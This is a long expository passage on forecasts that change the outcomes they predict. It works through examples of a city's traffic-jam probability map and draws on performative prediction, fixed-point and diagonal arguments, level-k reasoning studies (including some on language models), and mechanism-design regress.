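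Steepness can also make a correct map hard to find. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses recent work on the corresponding problem for predictive models. When the data respond strongly enough to the model, finding a single stable model is "PPAD-hard". This means it is at least as hard as computing the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, for which nobody knows a fast general method. The city could face a problem this hard if readers compare many rows of its map.

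### Whether real crowds jump

How much this matters depends on whether real audiences react smoothly, which people have disputed since Simon's 1954 paper. The cosmologist John Barrow, in his book *Impossibility*, rejected Simon's proof. The economist Steven Durlauf replied in his review of the book, *Taking it to the limits* (Times Higher Education, 1998), that Simon wanted only to show that a poll can logically be both published and accurate, which doesn't depend on the assumption Barrow attacked. Barrow answered (*In short*, 1998) that Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to discrete systems such as choices.

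Durlauf is right about logical compatibility, because a single example establishes it, such as a town whose voters ignore polls. But whether a correct forecast or a correct map exists for a particular audience depends on facts about that audience. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) had already argued that the burden of Simon's proof is more sociological than mathematical. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (Polakow, Gebbie and Flint, 2023) cites *The Grunberg/Modigliani and Simon possibility theorem* (Henshel, 1995) for the view that the theorem rarely applies, because it assumes continuous reactions, which conflict with what we understand about society.

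The best defence of smoothness is that a crowd averages many separate decisions. The forum post *Fixed points and free will* applies Brouwer's theorem to a person who acts at random, with probabilities that depend continuously on what she hears about herself. The post acknowledges that the argument depends entirely on this continuity, but describes it as plausible in some real cases. A commenter objects that a person can choose to follow a rule with no fixed point. One person can, but if each of a thousand drivers switches at a different forecast, the share who come changes by at most 0.1 percentage points at a time.

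Uncertainty smooths the threshold in a vote. A candidate with 50.1% wins and one with 49.9% loses, but a forecaster can only estimate the final share. Suppose her estimate has a standard deviation of one percentage point. A candidate expected to get 50.5% then wins with probability 69%, and one expected to get 49.5% wins with probability 31%. Instead of jumping, the probability of winning rises steeply, by up to 40 points per point of expected vote share. If complacent supporters reduce the candidate's share by a tenth of a point for each point the forecast rises, the slope of the response map is at most 4 in magnitude. Even if everyone read the map, rounding to whole percentages would then cause an error of at most 2.5 points.

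Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, assumes a smooth curve for how a candidate's chance of winning depends on the forecast when supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. If the candidate would otherwise have an 80% chance, Chan's formula gives a 50% chance after a forecast of 100% and a 69% chance after a forecast of 80%. A forecast of about 73% is correct, because the chance of winning after it is also about 73%. Chan doesn't fit the curve to elections.

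Averaging fails when one decision affects many people. Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps are common wherever decision-makers act on whether a prediction passes a cutoff. Their example is schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is too low. They report a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff in Wisconsin, but *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) concludes only that the warning system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage. The jump would be in the harmful direction, since students just above the cutoff get no help. But if help adds five percentage points to a student's chance of graduating, the best available forecast is wrong by only about 2.5 points.

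*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) allows any jump and lets the forecaster randomise instead. At the bridge, she could toss a coin each morning to choose between announcing 49% and 50%. The bridge would jam on half of all mornings, so her forecasts would be about right on average, though each would be wrong by about 30 points.

Crowds can also change their behavior suddenly without any official cutoff, because people copy one another. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud compared birth rates, mobile phone sales and the end of applause in concert halls with a model of people who have different inclinations but imitate each other. In the model, change is gradual when imitation is weak and sudden when it is strong. All three datasets fitted the predicted relation between a change's peak speed and its duration, and some applause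 stopped all at once.

Simulations of emergencies show similar behaviour. In *Effects of Property Recovery Incentives and Social Interaction on Self-Evacuation Decisions* (2026), near one critical setting, runs with the same setting could end with either everybody leaving or only about 40% doing so. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) used language models to play depositors in a version of the American bank failures of March 2023. When panic spread weakly from Silicon Valley Bank, depositors at First Republic withdrew 20–25% of their money, and the bank often survived. When it spread strongly, withdrawals reached 35% within about a day, the level at which the simulated authorities seize a bank. Both results depend on the simulations' assumptions, and neither simulation varied a published forecast. The two strengths of contagion, 0.1 and 0.5, are also too far apart to show whether withdrawals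 jump at some point between them or rise steeply.

Even if real crowds behave like this, imitation creates a different problem from the one at the bridge. When people follow what they expect others to do, a higher forecast or entry raises the outcome. Evacuations and bank runs are therefore evidence for audiences like the logistic one, with several correct entries and a map that has to jump. As with single forecasts, only a drop across the diagonal can rule out every correct entry. Drivers who all share a threshold can cause such a drop, but an institution that steps in to prevent the predicted harm can cause one more reliably. For example, a government might guarantee deposits once the stated probability of a run reaches 50%, or order an evacuation once the stated risk of deaths passes a limit.

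Such an institution can keep a map from staying true even if hardly anyone reads it. Suppose every driver at the bridge is a face-value reader, but the road authority looks up the morning's entry and opens a second crossing whenever it is 50% or more, which cuts the probability of a jam to 20%. After an announcement of 30%, any entry below 50% leads to a probability of 80%, and any other entry leads to 20%, so no entry for 30% can be correct. Only one official has read the map, but after that announcement her decision has the same effect as if every driver had read it.

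## Whether correcting the map comes to an end

A city that finds its published table wrong can correct it in two ways. It can work out what happens now that drivers have the table, publish those results as a new table, and repeat this whenever the new table is wrong. Or it can leave the table in place and publish a second report on how people react to tables, then a third on how they react to the second. Either way, the city risks the endless correction that Morgenstern predicted for single forecasts.

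### Replacing the map again and again

Take the tunnel, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, and let half the drivers read the map. The city first publishes f, so the entry for a forecast of 0% is 90%. With that map in drivers' hands, the probability of a jam after a forecast of 0% is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.54.

The city prints 54% instead. The lower number attracts more map readers, and the probability rises to 68.4%. Further corrections give 62.6%, 64.9% and 64.0%, and the entries approach 64.3%, the entry in the tunnel's self-consistent map.

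Each correction overshoots, but by less than the one before. Raising an entry by one point lowers the outcome by 0.8 points among map readers. They are half the drivers, so the overall outcome falls by 0.4 points. Each new entry is therefore 0.4 times as far from the correct value as the last one, and on the other side of it. After four corrections, every row of the map is within a point of its correct value. If all the drivers read the map, the factor is 0.8 and the same accuracy takes 17 corrections.

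At the bridge, where drivers all switch at 50%, the result depends on how many of them read the map:

| Audience and forecast | First map | 1st correction | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel, 50% map readers, forecast 0% | 90% | 54% | 68.4% | 62.6% | 64.9% |
| Bridge, 25% map readers, forecast 30% | 80% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Bridge, 75% map readers, forecast 30% | 80% | 35% | 80% | 35% | 80% |

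If 25% of drivers read the map, one correction is enough. Those drivers stay away whether the entry is 80% or 65%, so the second map produces the same traffic as the first. If 75% read it, an entry of 80% keeps so many away that the probability drops to 35%. Correcting the entry to 35% brings them all back and returns the probability to 80%, so the city would have to keep correcting the map forever.

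The condition in Banach's theorem that guarantees a single self-consistent map also guarantees that corrections settle on it, because each correction shrinks the distance to that map by at least a fixed proportion. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same result for predictive models that engineers retrain on the data their last model produced. In earlier work with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, they proved that retraining can diverge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. Corrections can still settle when an assumption fails. The bridge example doesn't meet the condition, because the drivers' reaction jumps, but with 25% map readers the city still needs only one correction.

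These calculations assume that drivers fully adjust to each map before the next one appears. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) drops that assumption and lets people's reaction depend on what they were doing before. Under similar conditions, retraining still comes within a distance δ of an equilibrium after a number of rounds that grows only with log(1/δ), so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of rounds. Slow adjustment can even help by preventing overshooting. If the probability of a jam at the tunnel moves only halfway to its new level before the city reprints the map, the entries for 0% run 90%, 72%, 66.6%, 65.0%.

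Corrections can also settle on an answer nobody chose. In the newspaper's bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. If every depositor reads the map, each correction replaces an entry m with f(m), so an entry slightly above 60% rises towards 90% with each correction, and one slightly below 60% falls towards 10%. If the newspaper first prints f and keeps correcting it, it will end up with about 10% in the row for 59% and about 90% in the row for 61%. Both entries are correct, but which depositors panic depends on where the corrections started.

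### What a cycle proves

The bridge with 75% map readers has no self-consistent map, but the endless alternation between 80% and 35% does not prove this, because corrections can alternate even when a correct entry exists. Suppose drivers respond a little more gradually, so that the probability of a jam falls in a straight line from 80% when they believe 45% to 20% when they believe 55%. If 75% of them read the map and the oracle announces 30%, the corrected entries again alternate between 80% and 35%, although an entry of about 51.4% would be correct. Map readers who believed 51.4% would by themselves produce a probability of 41.8%, face-value readers would produce 80%, and 0.75 × 41.8% + 0.25 × 80% is about 51.4%.

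The city can find the accurate entry, 51.4%, by making smaller corrections. If it moves the entry only a tenth of the way from the old figure towards the observed outcome each time, the entry goes from 80% to 75.5%, then to 71.5%, and is within a point of 51.4% after ten corrections. At the original bridge, the same procedure keeps the entry moving around 50%, always wrong by at least 15 points. No entry there can be accurate, because every entry below 50% leads to an outcome of 80% and every other entry leads to 35%. The procedure's failure alone would not prove this, since another procedure might have succeeded.

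Rounding makes cycles common. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that when players choose from a limited range of whole numbers and repeatedly give the best reply to the last choice, they must eventually return to a number they have already used, and then either stay on it or cycle. In one of their examples, two people each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the pool. If the pool has ten items, the best reply to a claim of seven is three and the best reply to three is seven, but a claim of five is the best reply to itself.

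A map printed in whole percentages behaves in the same way. When half the tunnel's drivers read the map, no whole percentage is exactly right for the entry for a forecast of 20%, and the entry ends up alternating between 59% and 58%. That one-point cycle is too small to matter, but the cycle at the bridge is 45 points wide.

An oracle that can predict people's reactions can make all these corrections in private and publish only the last map, as it can with a single forecast.

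### Maps of reactions to maps

The city could add to its table instead of replacing it. The table was wrong because it left out the effect of its own publication, so the city might publish F, which gives the outcome for every map it could publish and every forecast it could then announce. A driver could look up the current map and the day's forecast in this second-level report to find the probability of a jam when that map is public.

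But F gives the outcome when only a map and a forecast are public. Once the city has published F, drivers can react to F as well. The city then needs a third-level report, which gives the outcome for every combination of second-level report, map and forecast, but that report won't account for reactions to its own publication either.

The reports also grow very fast. Suppose there are only two possible forecasts, low and high, and only two outcomes, jam and no jam.

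| Report | Number of entries | Number of possible reports |
|---|---|---|
| Map | 2 forecasts | 2² = 4 |
| Second level | 4 maps × 2 forecasts = 8 | 2⁸ = 256 |
| Third level | 256 second-level reports × 4 maps × 2 forecasts = 2,048 | 2²⁰⁴⁸, a number with 617 digits |

The Scientist AI's forecasts have seven binary digits, so there are 127 possible forecasts. Each entry in a map can also take 127 values, which already makes about 10²⁶⁷ possible maps. The city couldn't print a second-level report covering them all, let alone a third-level one.

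A self-consistent map ends this regress at the first level. The oracle needs F to find such a map, but it can use F in private. The city then publishes only the map, so drivers have no further report to react to. The statement "if this map is public, a forecast of 20% will be followed by a jam with probability 58.6%" already accounts for drivers' reactions to the map.

### Readers who work out the next level themselves

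Keeping F private may not help, because drivers can work out the next level themselves. A driver who knows roughly how other drivers behave can predict what they will do after reading the map.

Suppose half the tunnel's drivers read the map and the oracle announces 20%. If the city has printed f, a map reader finds a probability of 74%. She realises that the other map readers have found 74% too and that many of them will stay away. She calculates that the probability will therefore be 52.4%, and decides to come. If the others make the same calculation, 52.4% is also wrong, and she has to recalculate.

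If the city has printed the self-consistent map, she finds 58.6%. If she then works out what will happen once drivers have read that figure, she gets 58.6% again, however many times she repeats the reasoning, so she has no reason to act on any other number.

This reply works only if she is right about the other drivers. If she wrongly thinks three quarters of them read the map, she expects a probability of 50.9%. If every map reader makes the same mistake, the true probability becomes 61.7% and the printed 58.6% is about three points too low. The city can correctly answer that F was always meant to cover whatever people do after reading the map, including any sums they get wrong, so the mistake belongs in the oracle's estimate of F and doesn't call for another level. But the oracle then has to know what drivers believe about one another, which is much harder to observe than how many of them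 look at a table.

The objection is stronger when several self-consistent maps exist. A depositor who reads a map with 10% in every row can work out that a map with 90% in every row would have been just as true. As long as she thinks other depositors believe the 10%, she should believe it too. But if she suspects that they have noticed the alternative and are nervous, she has a reason to withdraw her money, and so do they.

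Where no self-consistent map exists, the objection succeeds. At the bridge with 75% map readers, whatever entry the city prints, a thoughtful driver has reason to expect a different result from the one printed. The city would therefore like some other way to stop correcting the map.

### Stopping when the effects are small

Most readers don't need exact agreement. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that even when all the conditions for convergence hold, repeated retraining reaches the stable model only after infinitely many rounds. In practice, engineers stop once an update changes the model by less than a chosen threshold.

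This rule is useful for a published map because the next correction to each entry is exactly as large as that entry's error. The correction would replace the entry with the outcome that follows when the current map is public. If no entry would change by more than one point, no entry is wrong by more than one point, and the city can leave the map alone. At the tunnel with half the drivers reading the map, the first four corrections to the row for 0% are 36, 14.4, 5.8 and 2.3 points. The fifth would be 0.9 points, so a city that promises accuracy to one point can stop after four. At the bridge with 75% of drivers reading the map, every correction is 45 points, so the city can never stop under this rule.

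The rule is quick to apply if the oracle can calculate the outcomes, but very slow if the city has to observe them. For a single row with a true probability near 65%, the city would need about 8,700 mornings with the same announcement, or nearly 24 years, before the observed frequency was 95% likely to be within one percentage point of the true probability. Getting within five points would take about 350 mornings, and by then the share of drivers who read the map may have changed.

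A tolerance can also end the regress of levels if fewer people read each report than the one before. Suppose a tenth of the bridge's drivers read the map, and a tenth of those also read a second-level report. The probability of a jam changes by at most 60 points times the share of drivers who change their minds. The map's readers can therefore shift it by up to 6 points, and the second report's readers, who are 1% of all drivers, by up to 0.6. A city that promises accuracy to one point needs no third report. If instead half of all drivers read the map, and half of each report's readers go on to the next, the maximum effects are 30, 15, 7.5 and so on, and drop below one point only at the sixth report, counting the map as the first.

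Readership doesn't have to shrink like this. A newspaper might ignore the map and then report at length on the discovery that drivers react to it. Even a small readership can still change the outcome if it includes the official who can open a second crossing.

### Readers who reason only a few steps

The regress of levels also ends if readers don't follow it very far. Economists study this with the level-k model. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level-0 players, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 players, and so on.

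Much of the evidence comes from the guessing game, which is won by the player whose guess is closest to two thirds of the average. Starting from 50, a player who reasons one step picks 33, one who reasons two steps picks 22, and one who reasons endlessly picks 0. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this game and two variants with different fractions, in groups of 15 to 18 people. In the two-thirds version, the average first guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were close to one or two steps of reasoning, and only 6–10% were at three steps or more.

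Other games give similar results. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11-20 Money Request Game*, let two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both received what they asked for, and a player who asked for exactly one shekel less than the other got 20 more. A player who doesn't reason about the other asks for 20, and each step of reasoning lowers the request by one. Almost all subjects showed at most three steps. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, fitted a related model to many games and found an average of 1.5 steps.

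At the bridge, a level-0 driver believes the announced forecast, and a level-1 driver believes the map's entry. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else believes the entry, and responds to that. Suppose the oracle announces 30% and the entry is 80%. Level-0 drivers come. Level-1 drivers expect a jam and stay away. Level-2 drivers expect the others to stay away, so they come. Level-3 drivers expect the others to come, so they stay away, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels.

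Now suppose that 25% of drivers are at level 0, 25% at level 1, 30% at level 2, 15% at level 3 and 5% at level 4, which averages 1.5. The even levels add up to 60%, so the probability of a jam is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. If the city prints 56% instead of 80%, everybody behaves as before and the entry is correct. After a high forecast, 44% is correct for the same reason. So the bridge has a self-consistent map even though 75% of its drivers read the map, because the reactions of odd-level and even-level readers partly cancel out. This was impossible when all those readers simply believed their entry.

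The city would be unwise to rely on this, because the calculation requires knowing the share of drivers at each level and what each driver believes about the others. In the model of Camerer and colleagues, players expect the others to be spread over all the levels below their own. With that belief, the same drivers produce a probability of 47% after an entry of 56%. Level-k drivers also misread a self-consistent map. A level 2 driver assumes that nobody else reasons as many steps ahead as she does, so she overrides an entry that already accounts for her reaction.

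Repetition doesn't seem to make people reason much further. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter had subjects play the game repeatedly and found little learning at best. But people who reason only a few steps can still end up far from their first guesses if they keep getting new information. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and after each one she wrote all the numbers on the blackboard. The most common depth stayed at two steps, but people took those steps from the last round's average, so their guesses kept falling. A city that republishes its map after every correction also gives drivers a new starting point each time, so it can't count on their limited depth of reasoning to keep the outcome stable.

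### Language models as readers

Some drivers will have software read the map for them. If the software is an assistant based on a language model and it picks the route, the city needs to know how many steps ahead the model reasons. Experiments with people don't predict that well.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 language models play the guessing game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. For 21 of the models, the guess depended clearly on the description. Their median guess was 20 when the prompt described the opponents as humans and 0 when it described them as other AI models. For 12 of the 21, the typical guess against other AI models was exactly 0, the answer reached by reasoning without end. Kim treats the difference as a measure of self-awareness, which is a strong conclusion to draw from it. The result is more useful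 to a map's publisher as evidence that the same model reasons to a different depth depending on who it expects the other readers to be.

The models may have memorised the answer, because the guessing game's solution is all over the internet. Teo (2026) argues for something like this in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Teo tested one family of open models, Qwen 2.5, at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In a repeated game about contributing to a common fund, human contributions decline from round to round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the prompt gave the game no fixed end, yet they kept contributing in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last. Teo thinks the models recognise the type of game and retrieve a level of reasoning for it, rather than working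 one out from the situation.

Zhang and Sarkar tried to rule out memory by changing the games. They also made each depth of reasoning lead to a different action, so that the action reveals the depth. They then tested four models against opponents at levels 0 to 9, which require one to ten steps of reasoning. When the prompt described the opponent's level, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro chose exactly the right action in 71–93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41–54%, mostly because it stopped one step short when the task needed more than four steps. It was within one step in at least 91% of trials. The models nearly always calculated each best reply correctly and went wrong by taking the wrong number of steps.

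Ten steps is far more than people reason in experiments, so a city with many such readers can't assume that the regress ends after two or three. Stopping one step short is a serious mistake at the bridge, where each extra step reverses the decision. An assistant that reasons four steps when it needed five sends its driver onto the road when she should have stayed at home. The same mistake matters much less at the tunnel, because the response there is gradual and each further step changes the expected probability by less than the last.

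A traffic assistant would also lack the description of its opponents that helped the models score so well. In a second set of trials, Zhang and Sarkar gave the models 30 of the opponent's past moves and left them to infer the level. Even with the least noisy moves, accuracy ranged from 81–91% in a modified version of the money request game to below 3% in a bargaining game. To predict F for an audience of language models, an oracle would have to predict these errors too, and they vary widely between games that call for the same kind of reasoning.

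### One space for every level

Economists found a regress with the same structure when they studied sellers who compete by choosing rules instead of prices. They call these rules mechanisms. A mechanism, such as an auction, turns buyers' messages into a result. A seller's mechanism can depend on what the other sellers are doing, as when a shop promises to match any competitor's price. If two shops each promise to match the other, their promises don't set a price. Han (2021) describes the problem in *Robust Equilibria in General Competing Mechanism Games*: "my mechanism depends on the competitor's mechanism, his mechanism depends on mine".

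The regress arises through buyers even if sellers never observe each other's mechanisms. A buyer knows which mechanisms the other sellers offer, and a seller may want to ask her about them. But those mechanisms may depend on what she reports about the first seller's mechanism, so a full answer has to describe rules that refer to other rules. Han and Xiong (2023) write in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* that Preston McAfee named this the "infinite-regress problem" in 1993.

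Epstein and Peters (1999), in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, answered this problem by building a universal set of mechanisms that covers all the levels. They constructed a language in which buyers can describe any competing mechanism, including one that depends on other mechanisms. The universal set contains the mechanisms permitted in any particular model of competition. Epstein and Peters call an equilibrium of such a model robust if it remains an equilibrium when sellers may use anything in the universal set. In a robust equilibrium, no seller could do better by switching to a higher-level mechanism.

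The language used in this construction is very complicated. In 2010, Takuro Yamashita found a simpler approach in which each buyer recommends a rule to the seller, and the seller uses the one that most buyers recommend, so nobody has to describe a hierarchy of mechanisms. For contracts that depend on other contracts, *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, by Celik and Peters, describes two ways in which earlier work avoided the regress. Most of the papers restrict which contracts people may sign, and one allows every conditional contract that can be written as a finite text.

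A city could likewise write all its reports in one language, instead of using a separate kind of report for each level. A report could then refer to any report in the language, including itself. By the counting above, any finite collection of reports would still leave some rules out, because two outcomes can be assigned to n reports in 2ⁿ ways, which is always more than n. A common language also doesn't guarantee that any report is true. At the bridge where 75% of drivers read the map, the city could describe the drivers' reaction at every level and still have no correct map to print.

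Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) later found that the universal set is itself incomplete. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, they let a seller tell different buyers different things about how her mechanism works. An auctioneer, for example, might reveal her minimum price to some bidders and hide it from others. Earlier authors had assumed that each seller announces her rule publicly and that everybody knows the same about it. Without that assumption, some equilibria of the older models no longer hold, and new ones appear that even the universal mechanisms can't produce.

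In one example, buyers can force a seller to accept her worst possible result if they all cooperate. When the seller privately informs one buyer about her rule, his interests become the same as hers, and he stops cooperating with the other buyers. In another example, each buyer receives a signal that reveals a seller's decision only when combined with the other buyers' signals.

Attar and colleagues then repair the construction by having each seller ask every buyer for the buyer's private information and the signals the buyer has received from the other sellers. One round of signals and one round of replies are enough, since allowing more rounds adds no new equilibrium outcomes. So the regress still ends, but only in a larger space than the one Epstein and Peters built.

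Private messages can make a traffic map wrong in the same way. At the bridge where 25% of drivers read the map, the correct entry for a forecast of 30% is 65%. Suppose a taxi company privately sends that entry to its drivers, who make up 10% of the traffic and had taken the forecast as the actual probability of a jam. They now stay away, and the probability falls to 59%. The published map still shows 65%, and other drivers can't tell from it that the entry is wrong. The city can print 59% instead, which is correct for the new audience, but only if it finds out about the message.

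## A map that covers its own publication

Once a city writes all its reports in one language, a report can describe the effects of its own publication. The maps for the bridge and the tunnel omit one of those effects. They give the probability of a jam after each possible announcement, but not the probability on a morning when the map is public and the oracle announces nothing.

### The dilemma

Suppose the city wants a complete map, one that gives the right probability for every situation its publication creates. Five premises together rule this out at the bridge:

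1. On some mornings the map is public and the oracle is silent.
2. A complete map has an entry for those mornings, the own-publication entry.
3. That entry is a single number, v.
4. Drivers read v and respond as they would to an announced forecast of v, so the probability of a jam on a silent morning is f(v).
5. No number satisfies f(v) = v.

So any number the city prints is false, because a number below 50% leads to 80% and any other number leads to 20%. If the city leaves the entry out, an engineer can't use the map to find out how publishing it will affect traffic.

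The entry for the map's own publication causes trouble because its condition is already true when somebody reads it. The row for a 30% announcement applies only if the oracle announces 30%, whereas the own-publication entry applies every morning when the oracle announces no forecast.

The fourth premise assumes that every driver reads the entry. Suppose instead that a share s of them read it and the rest follow their habits, which by themselves would produce a jam with probability 60%. If we average the two groups as before, the probability on a silent morning is

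(1 − s) × 0.6 + s × f(v).

Let s be the share of drivers who read the entry. An entry below 50% makes the actual figure 0.6 + 0.2s, which is never below 50%, so the entry is always false. An entry of 50% or more makes the figure 0.6 − 0.4s, which is at least 50% only if no more than a quarter of drivers read the entry.

| Share of readers | Entry after a low announcement | Entry after a high announcement | Own-publication entry |
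|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 26% | 56% |
| 25% | 65% | 35% | 50% |
| 40% | 56% | 44% | none |
| 60% | none | none | none |

With 40% readers, the city can print a correct row for every announcement but not for silence. Habit keeps the probability only 10 points above the drivers' threshold, while a low announcement keeps it 30 points above, so fewer readers are enough to pull it below the threshold when the oracle is silent. A self-consistent map (claim B) can therefore exist even when no map can also cover its own publication (claim C). The city could still avoid the problem by having the oracle make an announcement every morning.

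A complete map exists for the tunnel, where drivers respond gradually. If half the drivers read the entry and habit again produces 60%, the entry v must satisfy v = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.8v), so v is about 53.6%.

### The diagonal argument

The dilemma concerns one audience. A more general argument shows that no language for reports contains a correct report for every possible audience.

Let e(r)(t) be the outcome that report r predicts if the city publishes report t. Each report predicts an outcome for every report in the language, including itself. Its own-publication entry, e(r)(r), is the outcome it predicts if the city publishes r. An audience is a rule h that gives the outcome h(t) after the city publishes t. Report r describes the audience correctly if e(r)(t) = h(t) for every t.

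Now take any rule g that changes every outcome into a different one, such as swapping "jam" and "clear". Imagine an audience that reads each report's own-publication entry and does otherwise:

h(t) = g(e(t)(t)).

If a report r described this audience correctly, e(r)(r) would equal h(r), which is g(e(r)(r)). But g changes every outcome, so no such report exists.

With two reports and two outcomes, the argument fits in a small table:

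| | If the city publishes A | If the city publishes B |
|---|---|---|
| Report A predicts | jam | clear |
| Report B predicts | jam | jam |
| The audience produces | clear | clear |

The own-publication entries lie on the diagonal from the top left, which gives the argument its name. Both entries predict a jam, so the audience keeps the road clear whichever report is published. Report A is therefore right about what happens if B is published but wrong about what happens if A is published, and Report B is wrong about both outcomes.

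The city could add a report C that correctly predicts a clear road after A and after B. But C also needs an entry for C itself. If that entry is "jam", the audience keeps the road clear, and if it is "clear", the road jams. Higuchi (2026) likewise notes in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* that enlarging a three-row table doesn't help, because each new row fails at its own diagonal entry. The counting argument already showed that a finite language must miss some audience. The diagonal argument constructs such an audience, and it also works for infinite languages.

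Report A in the table would be correct if the city deleted the entry about A's own publication. With some audiences, though, a report can be wrong even without that entry. Suppose that after A comes out, drivers read what B predicts about A and do the opposite, and that after B comes out, they read what A predicts about B and do the opposite. Given the predictions in the table, the road is then clear after A and jammed after B, so each report is wrong about the other. Something similar could happen if drivers check the city's map against a navigation company's.

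Yanofsky proves a general version of this in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*. The argument holds as long as the audience contradicts at least one entry in every row, whether or not that entry is on the diagonal. He asks whether self-reference causes the classic paradoxes, but doesn't answer the question.

The argument is a form of Georg Cantor's proof that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Each audience corresponds to the set of reports after which the road jams. There are more such sets than reports, so some audience has no report that describes it.

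*Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 1969; reprinted 2006) gives the general theorem behind this and several other results, including Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In terms of reports, if a language could describe every audience, then every rule g for changing outcomes would leave some outcome unchanged. Cantor's proof uses the contrapositive. Swapping "jam" and "clear" changes both outcomes, so no language can describe every audience. Higuchi shows that when audiences can respond in any way, a complete language exists only if there is just one possible outcome, in which case there is nothing to predict.

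### What the argument leaves open

Given a language, the diagonal argument constructs an audience that no report in that language describes correctly. It doesn't show that any single audience is impossible to describe in every language. In the two-report example, the road is clear whether the city publishes A or B. The city could keep both texts but redefine B to mean "clear after either report", and B would then be correct if the traffic stayed the same.

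B fails again only if drivers learn its new meaning and do the opposite of that too. The bridge's drivers would, because they respond to the number itself, whatever language the city prints it in. So any own-publication entry fails if they can read a single number from it. But this follows from the premises about how these drivers respond, and the city's new report might remain accurate with an audience that responds differently.

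The argument also depends on a rule g that changes every outcome. By the 1954 theorem, no such rule exists if outcomes are probabilities between 0 and 1 and people's responses vary continuously with the forecast. For example, suppose the report's entry for its own publication is v, and people who read it make the actual probability 0.9 − 0.8v. An entry of 50% is then correct, and any other entry is wrong.

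This removes the contradiction but doesn't provide a language that can describe every continuous audience. Suppose each report has a label between 0 and 1, and its predictions change continuously with both its own label and the label of the report it describes. Because the labels fill a closed range, there is some distance between labels within which no report's predictions differ by more than 10 points. An audience's response can change by 20 points within that distance and still be continuous, but no report describes such an audience.

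McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, claims a more general result. Under a technical condition, no space can continuously label all the continuous functions from itself to the range from 0 to 1. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies decision theory for AI, posed the question about agents that choose between two actions, with probabilities that depend continuously on which other agent they are observing. McCallum concludes that no space of agents contains an agent for every such policy, unless closeness between agents is defined more strictly when they act than when others observe them. Even then, he thinks his example may be too large for practical use. The paper is a preprint, and Higuchi describes the scope of its results without reproducing the proofs, so the general claim is less secure than the simple case with labels from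 0 to 1.

This hardly matters for most cities, because a city has one audience and needs only one report that describes it. Such a report exists for the tunnel.

### Reports that run as programs

An own-publication entry requires a report to refer to itself. We know from computer science that a finite text can contain a full description of itself. Suppose each report is a program that prints a prediction. According to Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, for any mechanical method of turning programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Higuchi uses the theorem to obtain a program that prints its own number in a list of all programs.

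The two versions must behave alike, but their texts can differ. For example, if the method replaces each program with the next one in the list, it leaves no program unchanged. The theorem still guarantees that somewhere in the list two neighbouring programs do exactly the same thing.

If drivers do the opposite of what they read, the method turns a program p into the program "run p, then print the other outcome". By the theorem, some program behaves like its transformed version. It can't print "jam", because the transformed version would then print "clear", and it can't print "clear" for the same reason. So a self-consistent program exists for these drivers too, but it must run forever without printing an answer.

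A program can also run forever when a correct answer exists. For the tunnel's drivers, suppose the method turns a program p into one that runs p and then prints 0.9 minus 0.8 times the result. A program that prints 0.5 behaves like its transformed version. But the standard proof of the theorem constructs a different program, which computes its own transformed version and runs it. The transformed version starts by running the original program, which runs the transformed version again, and so on without end. An oracle that simulated readers who were simulating it could get stuck in the same way. To get 50%, it would have to solve v = 0.9 − 0.8v directly.

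Suppose the city allows only programs that always answer, and that one program can work out every entry in the resulting language and always finish. Another program could then look up each report's own-publication entry and print the opposite. This second program would also always answer, but by the diagonal argument the language would not include it. Higuchi uses this kind of argument to prove that no such language includes every yes-or-no program that always answers.

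If the city allows programs that may run forever, one language can include every program. The contradiction disappears because a program that gives the opposite of another program's answer will also run forever if that answer never arrives. The city would then want to remove the reports that never answer, but Alan Turing's halting theorem shows that no program can decide in every case whether another will finish.

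Mathematicians count two programs as agreeing on an input if both run forever on it. This agreement is of little use to the city, because the bridge either jams or stays clear while the program is still running, and the report has predicted neither. The report avoids a false statement by making no prediction, just like a map that has no entry for its own publication.

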